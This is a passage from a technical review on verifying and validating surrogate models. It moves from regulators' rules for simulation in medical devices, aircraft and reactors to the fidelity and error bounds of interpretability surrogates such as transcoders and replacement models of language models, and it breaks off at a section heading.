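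In 2014, the FDA authorised HeartFlow's software, accepting a model in place of a measurement. The software uses a scan of a patient's heart arteries to calculate how much a narrowing reduces the blood pressure beyond it, which doctors otherwise measure by threading a wire into the artery. Pathmanathan uses HeartFlow to explain why a model inside a device needs a different review. When a manufacturer simulates its own implant, the FDA can examine the results before approving the device, but HeartFlow's model makes new predictions for every patient. The FDA therefore has to judge in advance how reliable those predictions will be.

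A surrogate that makes new predictions after approval raises the same problem. But HeartFlow's model replaces a measurement, not a more computationally intensive simulation, so its approval is weak evidence of whether the FDA would accept a neural surrogate for a simulation.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires tests where experience has not shown structural analysis to be reliable, as its *Proof of Structure* (2014) explains. The FAA says the basic intent of this rule has not changed since the early 1940s. The requirement for prior experience is hard to meet with a new type of surrogate.

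The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed more detailed advice. In EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on aircraft structures, applicants should establish the validation domain and justify any extrapolation beyond it. What more they need depends on how far the intended use overlaps that domain:

- **The intended use lies inside the validation domain.** Manufacturers typically test a new aircraft under its most critical loads. They can then use the validated model for the less critical ones.
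- **The two overlap partly.** A manufacturer might increase the permitted weight of an approved aircraft and calculate the effect of the higher loads. The existing model may still be valid, perhaps with limited extra testing.
- **The intended use lies outside.** A model validated for bird strikes on metal cannot be used for a composite structure without further validation, usually with new tests.

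EASA finds partial overlap the hardest case to judge. It suggests, as one option, requiring more tests above a threshold, such as when the calculated strain exceeds 80% of the permitted maximum. This directs testing to places with little margin, but a badly wrong model could predict low strain where the true strain is high, as the Sleipner calculation did with shear force. EASA also warns that many small design changes can add up to a large one, even if each seems too minor to need new validation.

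Manufacturers should record the model's assumptions, limitations and software versions, and keep enough information to reproduce the results for as long as the design is in service. This may require storing old computers as well as files. EASA lists reduced-order modelling among the choices that applicants should document and justify, but sets no separate test for accepting it. EASA's draft memorandum would not be binding even when final. In December 2025, EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed its public comments as under review.

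The procedure for aircraft seats is better established. The US rule quoted in the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012) requires the manufacturer to show that a seat is safe, either by dynamic crash tests or by analysis based on such tests of a similar seat. The current guidance, the FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2024), covers computer models validated by these tests, so a model can replace some tests but not all.

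According to FAA slides on the same method (2012), an applicant is entitled to a document stating that the FAA considers the model validated for its intended use. The document may list the model's limitations, the software version and the type of computer. Manufacturers should run the certification analysis on the same hardware and software they used for validation. Applied to a neural surrogate, this rule would tie the approval to one set of trained weights.

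In a few areas, simulation may replace testing altogether. *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026), from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, describes how piloted simulator flights can partly or fully replace flight tests of a vertical take-off aircraft's response to its pilot.

### Nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews what it calls an *evaluation model*, which includes the computer programs, inputs, assumptions and procedures for analysing a particular class of accident. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.203 (2005) describes a 20-step process in four stages. Applicants first specify the accident, the type of plant and the outputs that matter, and rank the physical processes by importance. They then gather experimental data and assess any scaling distortions. After building the model, they compare its parts and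 the whole with data, and estimate the remaining bias and uncertainty.

Experiments are still necessary. The applicant defines the range of use at the start, and the NRC commonly attaches limitations and conditions when it approves a method. An operator who wants to use the method outside those conditions has to justify that use separately.

### Rules for learned models

The FDA's 2023 guidance excludes models based purely on machine learning. Pathmanathan describes a network trained on the results of a physics-based simulation as a hybrid, which the guidance partly covers. The FDA advises separating the two components as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics and using the agency's other resources for the network. For a neural surrogate, the manufacturer would have to support both the simulation and the network's approximation of it, but the guidance does not specify how to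 combine the two errors.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on using AI to support decisions about drugs follows much the same steps as V&V 40, from defining a question and a context of use to judging whether the model is adequate. *Challenges and Opportunities in Credibility Assessment of Computational Models* (Behandish, Stinville and colleagues) proposes adapting the guidance to engineering. Its case study is a set of AI models that predict an alloy's long-term fatigue and creep from early changes seen under a microscope. This takes days instead of weeks or months, but it makes validation harder, because engineers can check the long-term predictions only by running the slow tests that the models are meant to avoid.

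EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning mainly covers networks that operate in aviation systems, not surrogates that help certify a structure. In it, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. This requirement would also be useful for a surrogate, alongside a validation domain.

ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but ASME's March 2026 list of standards includes no publication from the group. Joshua Kaizer, who chairs the subcommittee and reviews reactor models at the NRC, writes in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* that the group is now concentrating on a framework for assessing credibility. He proposes one for models that predict physical quantities.

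Kaizer objects that most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgment, and so may miss kinds of error that nobody has met before. Kaizer instead starts with axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and works out what evidence would reasonably demonstrate each one. The proposal treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers have knowledge beyond the data. For example, a formula for a beam's sag and a curve fitted to ten tests must both agree with those tests, but an engineer using the formula can also cite the theory of elasticity when predicting the sag under an untested load.

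This would let engineers assess a surrogate and its simulation within the same framework. Someone would still have to judge whether the axioms are complete and whether the evidence for each is good enough.

Jakeman and colleagues offer more practical advice, in sixteen recommendations for machine learning models of physical systems:

| Area | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Defining the problem | 1. State the purpose and existing knowledge. 2. Specify the verification, calibration, validation and application domains. 3. Choose the quantities of interest. 4. Justify the type of model. |
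| Verification | 5. Test the code on idealised problems. 6. Test the accuracy on realistic benchmarks. |
| Validation | 7. Calibrate with probabilities. 8. Validate against the needs of the intended use. 9. Quantify the uncertainty of predictions. |
| Continuing work | 10. Document the data. 11. Document how they were processed. 12. Measure sensitivity to training choices. 13. Record how the model's settings were chosen. 14. Test the software and make results reproducible. 15. Compare the model with alternatives. 16. Explain how it makes predictions. |

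For verification, Jakeman and colleagues recommend repeating the training with different samples and random starting points, rather than relying on a single error on held-back data. If ten repeats give errors between 1% and 6%, a team that trained only once and got 1% was lucky. They also suggest a test similar to a manufactured solution, in which engineers generate data from a network with known weights, train another network on those data, and check whether it reproduces the first network's predictions. A failure would point to a problem with the code, the training or the amount of data, but passing would not show that the network can represent a real physical system.

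Jakeman and colleagues offer these recommendations to start a discussion and do not claim that they are complete or apply to every model. They leave it to the people who will rely on the predictions to decide how much error is acceptable. The sixteenth recommendation gives engineers something else to validate, because an explanation of a neural network is often itself a simplified model of that network. They need evidence that the explanation is accurate before they rely on it.

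## Verification and validation of interpretability surrogates

Researchers use interpretability surrogates to understand a network, not to save computing time. Nobody can follow the billions of multiplications behind a network's answer, so researchers replace part of the network with something simpler and study that instead. Their conclusions depend on whether the simpler version gives the same answers as the original and reaches them in the same way.

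### What each surrogate replaces

Most of this work concerns language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) then processes each token separately. The main surrogates replace different amounts of this:

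| Surrogate | What it replaces | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature dictionary | The activations at one point in the network | All the layers before and after that point |
| Transcoder | The calculation inside an MLP | Attention and the other MLPs |
| Replacement model | Every MLP | Usually attention |
| Extracted circuit | Everything outside a chosen set of parts, which it disables | The network's own weights in the chosen parts |
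| Distilled tree or program | The whole network | Only the match between inputs and outputs |

A *sparse feature dictionary*, usually a small network called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a weighted sum of fixed vectors. Each vector represents a *feature*, which researchers hope corresponds to a recognisable concept. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a version in which an encoder scores every feature, the method sets all but the largest few scores to zero, and a decoder adds up the remaining vectors, weighted by their scores. Researchers can feed this reconstruction into the rest of the network to see whether the predictions change. A reduced-order model also combines fixed vectors, but it uses all of its snapshots every time, whereas a dictionary may hold over a hundred thousand features and use only a tiny fraction of them for each token.

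A dictionary describes what information the activations contain, but not how the network computes with it. A *transcoder* predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace that step of the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. A model with every MLP replaced by a transcoder is called a *replacement model*.

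To extract a *circuit*, researchers keep the parts of the network that seem to matter for a task and disable the rest. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these parts can be individual neurons. No learned approximation is necessary in that case. But a circuit that can do a task alone may not be what the network relies on. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) compares circuits from two models on four tasks. In one of the models, removing the circuits for two of the tasks hardly hurt performance.

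Researchers can also fit a decision tree or a short program to the network's outputs. The fitted model keeps none of the network's internal steps, so good agreement with the network is evidence only about the outputs.

### Two ways to apply the engineering terms

We could treat the network as reality, since nobody can predict its behaviour just by reading its weights and researchers study it by experiment. Comparing a surrogate with the network is then validation. We could also treat the network as a full-order model whose equations we know exactly. In that case the same comparison is verification, and validation means checking whether the conclusion holds for the system people actually use.

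Treating the network as reality encourages researchers to state which inputs their tests covered. But they could then call a surrogate "validated" before anyone had looked at the deployed system, which may have extra instructions, search tools or newer weights. New weights can make a large difference. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with a version further trained in step-by-step reasoning. On text written by the reasoning model, the two disagreed about the most likely next token 39.2% of the time. On that text, even a perfect surrogate of the original model would be wrong about the newer model's most likely next token just as often.

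Treating the network as a full-order model keeps verification separate from validation. It also reminds researchers that they know every step of the network's calculation, which could let them prove bounds on the surrogate's error. But "verification" can sound more rigorous than the work behind it. Theory predicts how fast a solver's error should shrink as its mesh is refined, but no such theory exists for transcoders, and most published checks only sample the error. These terms are still the better choice for a safety decision, provided that researchers also state the domain over which they compare the surrogate with the network, as they would for validation. If researchers only want to know how one particular network works, there is no deployed system and nothing further to validate.

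Interpretability adds another link, because people usually rely on a verbal description of the surrogate, such as "this feature detects requests for malware". Suppose that, on the same set of prompts, the description correctly predicts the surrogate's behaviour 90% of the time, the surrogate matches the network 95% of the time, and the network matches the deployed system 98% of the time. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so they add up like the three errors in the bracket example, and the description is wrong about the deployed system for 10% + 5% + 2% = 17% of the prompts.

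An engineer rarely cares how a surrogate computes a peak stress, as long as the number is right. In interpretability, the surrogate's internal steps are the result, so matching the network's outputs is not enough. The quantity of interest may be an effect inside the network, such as how much one feature activates another.

The comparison is in one respect much easier than in engineering, because researchers with access to a network can run it as often as they like, record every activation, and repeat a test with almost no measurement noise. This nearly eliminates the experimental uncertainty covered by V&V 20. Outsiders can also make the comparison for some models, since McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released dictionaries and transcoders for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*.

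Validating a surrogate is difficult because there are too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Random sampling helps only with prompts from the same source. If a surrogate matches the network on all 59 randomly chosen prompts, Wilks's argument gives 95% confidence that it would match on at least 95% of prompts from that source, but no assurance about prompts from someone trying to make the network misbehave.

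### How often replacement models match the original

The best-known measurements come from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained *cross-layer transcoders* for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. When it replaced every MLP and attention was left in place, the resulting model's top next-token prediction matched the original's on 50% of test prompts.

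Ameisen and colleagues included only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, to exclude tokens too easy to be interesting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, gives the agreement figure as about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Agreement on unfiltered text from the Pile would probably be higher.

The errors build up from layer to layer. The transcoder's average reconstruction error, measured on activations from the original network, was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku. When the transcoder replaces every MLP, its errors alter the inputs to later layers, so those inputs differ from the activations it was trained on. Image models show the same problem. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), performance stayed close to the original when transcoders replaced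 only the late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers for every part of the image.

Later figures vary widely, partly because the tests differ. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a replacement model agreed with the original 0.6-billion-parameter model on 98.7% of tokens. The prompts, 50 for each stage, came from the memory tasks under study, so the result supports conclusions about those tasks but does not show that transcoders had improved since Anthropic's test.

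*Sparse Weight Decomposition* replaces all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices in GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model. The resulting model had a prediction loss of 3.90, roughly equivalent to guessing among 49 equally likely tokens. Further training reduced this to 3.44, or about 31 tokens. But this loss measures only how well a model predicts text, so a surrogate could improve by learning to predict text differently from GPT-2.

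Hu and colleagues had more success by replacing less of the model. They kept the older model's MLPs and trained transcoders to supply only the difference that the reasoning training had made. The table shows how often each version's chosen token differed from the reasoning model's, over 5 million tokens.

| Version | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Older model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the older model's MLPs | 28.5% |
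| The same, plus transcoders with 0.1 active features per layer and token | 13.6% |
| The same, plus transcoders with 10 active features per layer and token | 9.2% |
| Ordinary retraining of the MLPs, for comparison | 8.5% |

In the first row, two noticeably different models agreed on 61% of tokens because many tokens are easy to predict, so a high agreement rate means little without such a baseline. The transcoders came close to what ordinary retraining could achieve, and the combined model could write coherently for thousands of tokens. But the combined model explains only what the reasoning training changed, because the older MLPs are as hard to understand as before.

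They also tested one of their conclusions on the original reasoning model. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features. Removing these features from the surrogate more than halved the length of its responses without reducing accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the original model also shortened its responses, but accuracy fell slightly. The main conclusion therefore held for the original model, although hesitation could not be removed entirely without losing accuracy.

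### Correction terms that make a surrogate exact on one prompt

Since their replacement model was often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues did not use it directly to explain an answer. For each prompt, they built a *local replacement model*:

1. Run the original network on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Fix the attention patterns (which tokens each token draws on) and the scaling factors at their recorded values.
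3. Calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and add it back as a constant.

If $y(x)$ is the MLP's output for input $x$, $T(x)$ is the transcoder's, and $x_p$ is the input on prompt $p$, then

$$\varepsilon_p = y(x_p) - T(x_p), \qquad \hat{y}(x) = T(x) + \varepsilon_p$$

At $x = x_p$, the corrected output $\hat{y}$ equals the network's output, however inaccurate the transcoder is. For example, if the network calculates $x^2$, the transcoder calculates $2x$, and the prompt gives $x = 3$, the correction is $9 - 6 = 3$. Adding it to the transcoder's output gives $6 + 3 = 9$.

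| Input | Network | Surrogate | Corrected surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 3.1 | 9.61 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

This is calibration to a single data point, like fitting the beam model to the 1 kN test, so the match at $x = 3$ is no evidence for the surrogate. At $x = 1$ the correction makes the prediction worse. The correction is also more flexible than most engineering calibration, because every output of every MLP has its own correction, whereas in engineering a few adjustable numbers usually have to fit many measurements.

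Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation also matches the function's slope at that point, which the correction does not guarantee. In the example, when the input rises from 3 to 3.1, the network's output rises by 0.61 and the corrected surrogate's output rises by only 0.2. The slope matters because an explanation is largely a claim about what would happen if something changed.

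The local model is therefore best tested by making the same changes inside it and the original model, then comparing the effects. In one of several such tests, the changes were small and attention was fixed in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders matched the original's outputs more often but did slightly worse on this test, so choosing a surrogate by its output agreement could mean choosing one with less accurate internal steps.

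In another test, on 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation with the predicted effects was 0.72. In their case studies, they usually changed groups of related features and checked only the direction of the effect, at whichever layer gave the largest effect. This makes a prediction easier to confirm, much like choosing a validation criterion after seeing the results.

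Because the local model fixes the attention patterns, it also can't explain why Haiku attended where it did. After the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The local model traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why Haiku attended to it, which is probably because "Aunt" came just before it. It also doesn't show how Haiku identified the right answer to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Newer surrogates replace attention too. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a sparse substitute for it, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers models that combine this substitute with transcoders for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3. These surrogates can explain more, but they add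 another approximation whose error has to be measured.

Researchers can measure how much an explanation depends on the corrections. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open reimplementation, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and a small Llama model, meaning that roughly 80% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt through features, without passing through a correction term. The score does not measure how often the uncorrected surrogate gives the right answer. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a more demanding test, which replaces all 32 MLPs in an image generator, leaves out the corrections and compares the finished images for 512 prompts.

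A large correction can serve as a warning. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling, corrections accounted for almost everything on the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) similarly describes an image classification system that stops using a dictionary to adjust the classifier and returns to the original when the dictionary's reconstruction error is too large. A small correction is less informative, because a surrogate can reproduce the activations without computing them the way the model does.

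### The right output by the wrong mechanism

To test whether a surrogate recovers the true mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. They can build one, just as an engineer using a manufactured solution starts from a known answer.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) tests transcoders on a network that calculates the absolute value of each of its inputs separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the correct method. Olah then made one input, with its first three entries equal to 1 and the rest 0, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detected this input and produced the whole answer at once, although the original network does not treat it specially. Training had rewarded the transcoder for using few features, and producing one memorised answer uses fewer features than calculating three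 absolute values separately.

Olah reduced the problem by also training the transcoder to match the network's slopes, meaning how much each output changes when an input changes slightly. The memorising feature disappeared, though some other features remained slightly wrong. This is a preliminary result on a tiny network. Olah also expects a perfect match to be undesirable in real models, because some of their slopes probably come from unrelated concepts sharing the same neurons.

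Other constructed tests have exposed different faults. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a logic network that works in several steps. The transcoders reproduced its behaviour but represented it as a sum of single steps. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of dictionary explained about 67% of the variation in artificial activations, which would normally look fairly good, but one of them recovered only 3 of the 3,200 true features. A fourth type, which allows a fixed number of active features, recovered 99.9%. As with code verification, failure on a simple constructed problem is a good reason to doubt a surrogate, though success does not show that it is accurate for a real network.

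### Inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of what can happen outside a surrogate's domain. They trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine attention in the second layer by keeping only the four directions in which the vectors varied most.

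On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original. A different simplification, which made each token attend to only one other, did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so it would have made the original seem more capable than it was.

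Larger models trained on Java code showed a similar gap when tested on other programming languages, though not when tested on more deeply nested Java. The gap was widest for tasks that require precision, such as repeating a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement with the original model on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

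One cause is that a direction in which activations vary little may still matter. In a small network from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping the two main directions preserved an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a harder feature stayed at chance with fewer than four. A reduced-order model has the same weakness when its snapshots miss some behaviour, but an engineer can detect this from the residual.

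In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer surrogates, transcoders trained on ordinary text, on three other kinds of text. They then adapted each transcoder's output vectors to the new text using about 2,000 unlabelled activation examples, and left its feature scores unchanged. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss changed when the transcoder replaced the original calculation.

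| New text | GPT-2, unadapted | GPT-2, adapted | Pythia-1.4B, unadapted | Pythia-1.4B, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from after the model's training | 0.028 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| Financial filings | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| Prompts that invite false answers | 0.047 | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.028 |

These changes are small, but the explanation can change much more than the loss. For one prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", Lim and colleagues added up how strongly three features favoured nationalities over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original transcoder and +1.39 with the adapted one, so together the features went from opposing the answer to supporting it. The adapted transcoder's explanation is more plausible, since the model did predict a nationality, but other features also contributed and this is only one example.

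Adapting a surrogate in this way recalibrates it, so testing it requires additional text of the new kind. Someone also has to notice that the text has changed.

### From the surrogate to its description

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Hu and colleagues tested this by having a language model describe a feature from such texts, then use the description to identify other texts that activate it. The descriptions scored 0.82 to 0.84 on the texts with the strongest activations, compared with 0.50 for guessing, but only 0.69 to 0.73 on texts sampled evenly from all those that activated the feature. The descriptions are in effect calibrated on the strongest activations, and they are less accurate for the weaker ones, which are the majority.

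Even experts mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds two-digit numbers, where they could check each feature against all 10,000 possible sums. From text examples alone, they had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both descriptions fit 36 + 59, but only the first fits 32 + 53. Nobody can check a feature that seems to represent harmful requests this way, because nobody can list all the possible cases.

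## Error bounds for interpretability surrogates

Nobody can run every possible prompt, so a claim about untested prompts needs an error bound or at least a good estimate. Engineers bound the error of a reduced-order model by dividing the residual by a stability constant. In a language model, the closest thing to a residual is the *replacement error*, the difference between a layer's output and its surrogate's output for the same input. Anyone with the weights can compute this error for any prompt, but there is no useful stability constant for the layers that follow.

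### From replacement error to output error

Let $y$ be the layer's output, $\hat{y}$ the surrogate's output and $\varepsilon = y - \hat{y}$ the replacement error. Let $F$ be the rest of the network, ending in a score for how strongly the model favours refusing a request over answering it. If the slope of $F$ never exceeds $K$ in any direction, then

$$|F(y) - F(\hat{y})| \le K\,|\varepsilon|$$

The *Lipschitz constant* $K$ limits how much the score can change per unit of replacement error. In an invented example where the error has size 0.5 and $K$ is 40, the score may shift by as much as 20. If the margin in favour of refusal is 3 with the surrogate in place, this bound is too loose to establish whether the original model would also refuse. A guarantee would require $K$ to be below 6.

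Multiplying the error by the gradient $g$ of the score at $\hat{y}$, as the counterpart of the adjoint method, gives the estimate $g \cdot \varepsilon$. Suppose the gradient has length 2 and only a tenth of the error lies along it. The estimated shift is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1, far less than the margin. This is 200 times smaller than the bound because the slope here is 2 instead of 40 and the error mostly points in directions that hardly affect the score. But the estimate is not a guarantee, since the slope may change between $\hat{y}$ and $y$.

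A researcher can find the exact shift for a single prompt by running the network with and without the surrogate, so this doesn't require the gradient estimate or the bound. The gradient estimate is useful for dividing an output error among thousands of components without a separate run for each. A bound is useful when it covers a whole set of prompts, most of which nobody will ever run.

### Why worst-case amplification grows so large

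The simplest way to find a Lipschitz constant for a network is to combine the constants of its layers, mostly by multiplying them. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) tried to keep the result small by limiting the weights throughout training and modifying attention, which ordinarily has no finite constant that holds for all inputs. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a constant below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time. Matching the 39.4% of an ordinary model required a constant of $10^{264}$. If half of the layers contributed only the square root of that, their constant would still be $10^{132}$.

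The real network behaves much better than this. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the $10^{264}$ model exceeded 160, while the largest in the ordinary model was 148,480. The constant is so large because it covers a worst case in which every layer magnifies the error as much as it can, in the direction that the next layer magnifies most.

Replacing every layer adds a new error at each step. If $e_l$ bounds the error after layer $l$, $K_l$ is that layer's constant and $\eta_l$ is the new error, then

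$$e_l \le K_l\,e_{l-1} + \eta_l$$

With a new error of 0.1 at each layer and a constant of 3, the bound is 12.1 after five layers and about 2,950 after ten. With a constant of 0.5, the bound never exceeds 0.2. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) applies this formula to a *crosscoder*, a feature dictionary that reconstructs many layers from one set of features. The model studied had 33 million parameters and generated children's stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but *vacuous* (too loose to rule anything out) for the whole model.

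Much of the bound's looseness came from features that affect the same neuron. The proof treats each neuron as responding to its strongest feature and counts the others as error, but the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total on average. Penalising overlaps in training raised this share to 80% but increased the reconstruction error by about 20%.

Measurements of typical amplification are more encouraging, but they can't replace the constant. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a small disturbance grew quickly in a language model's first few layers, levelled off, and then shrank in the last layers. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) found that tiny rounding errors either grew rapidly in the early layers or vanished completely, depending on the input. An average over ordinary prompts could therefore miss the prompts where a replacement error matters most.

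### When the gradient estimate fails

Interpretability researchers already use gradient estimates widely, under the name *attribution patching*. This method estimates how much a component matters by approximating the effect of swapping its activation for the one from a slightly different prompt. It multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which covers every component in one backward pass without rerunning the network for each swap. The same calculation applies to a replacement error.

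Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared these estimates with actual reruns on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For a change $\delta$ in the activation, the estimate's error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta \cdot H\delta + \text{remainder}$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the gradient changes, and the remainder shrinks with the cube of the change. In the invented example, the slope along the error's direction is 0.2. If that slope rises by 24 for each unit of distance, the first term is ½ × 24 × 0.5² = 3. The true shift is then about 3.1 instead of 0.1, enough to reverse the decision.

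The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task it must recall a fact. The last two columns include the curvature term, calculated either once or in five smaller steps.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
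|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Across 14 combinations of model and task, the plain estimate's error ranged from 7% to 69%. The correction usually helped, but in Pythia activations changed so much that a single correction overshot. In GPT-2, the plain estimate ranked one attention component 27th in importance when it was 7th.

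Zhang and Wang also derive a limit on the remainder, which depends on how fast the curvature changes between the two activations. They estimated that rate from three points along the way, and the limit held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, so in engineering terms it is an error estimate rather than a bound. The size of the curvature term relative to the gradient estimate can still serve as a warning of large errors. On Pythia-410M, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only about a third of the flagged estimates were that wrong.

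*Saturation* can completely hide an effect from a gradient estimate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example equivalent to $1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the function rises by 0.993, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so a gradient taken there makes $x$ look almost irrelevant. Averaging the slope over the whole path fixes this. An average over five evenly spaced points gives 0.953 but takes five times as much computation. Attention has the same problem because it levels off when a token already receives nearly all or almost none of it. *AtP* (2024) describes how gradient estimates then miss components that matter.

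Errors can also interact. Suppose two replaced layers have errors $a$ and $b$, and the score contains the term $16ab$. Each error alone changes nothing, so both gradient estimates are zero. If both errors are 0.5, the score shifts by 4. Checking every pair of 10,000 components would take about 50 million calculations. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) improves the estimates by learning from a few actual reruns. It also warns that accurate estimates of separate effects do not show that a circuit is faithful when researchers change all its parts together.

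### Proofs built from explanations

Another way to get a bound is to start from an explanation of how the network works. In the *compact proofs* method, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it, a verifier program takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's performance. A good explanation should let the program avoid most of the computation needed to test every input. A wrong explanation leads to a low minimum but never a false one, because the program uses the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out.

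Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a very small transformer trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. It has one attention layer, no MLP and 32-dimensional activations. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points. In each one, attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, and the model copies the number it attends to most.

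The model has only 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. A proof's length here is the amount of arithmetic needed to carry it out, and the shorter proofs use more of the explanation. One step shows that if the model gets a set of related sequences right, each with at most three different numbers, it must also get the original sequence right. This leaves far fewer cases to check.

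| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the model's separate paths and check simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for combining varying terms more tightly | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Whole explanation, with a crude limit on one small path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

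The second proof is about 4 million times shorter than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than 5 percentage points lower. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the bound by 25 points. All five proofs are about the same models, whose true accuracy is 99.92%, so the lower bounds reflect only looseness in the proofs. Among proofs of similar length, those that simplified the attention pattern gave better bounds for the models in which that simplification was more accurate.

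*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared rival explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as reorderings of five objects, by the bounds that could be proved from each. The paper's new explanation gave tighter bounds than an earlier one, with shorter proofs. Comparing bounds is a stricter test than judging which explanation sounds more plausible, but this work too concerns small networks with a finite list of inputs.

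Gross and colleagues identify a serious obstacle to proving error bounds for larger models, which they call compounding structureless errors. A hundred errors of size 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but a proof that uses only their sizes must allow for 10. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up.

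### Circuits that provably match the network

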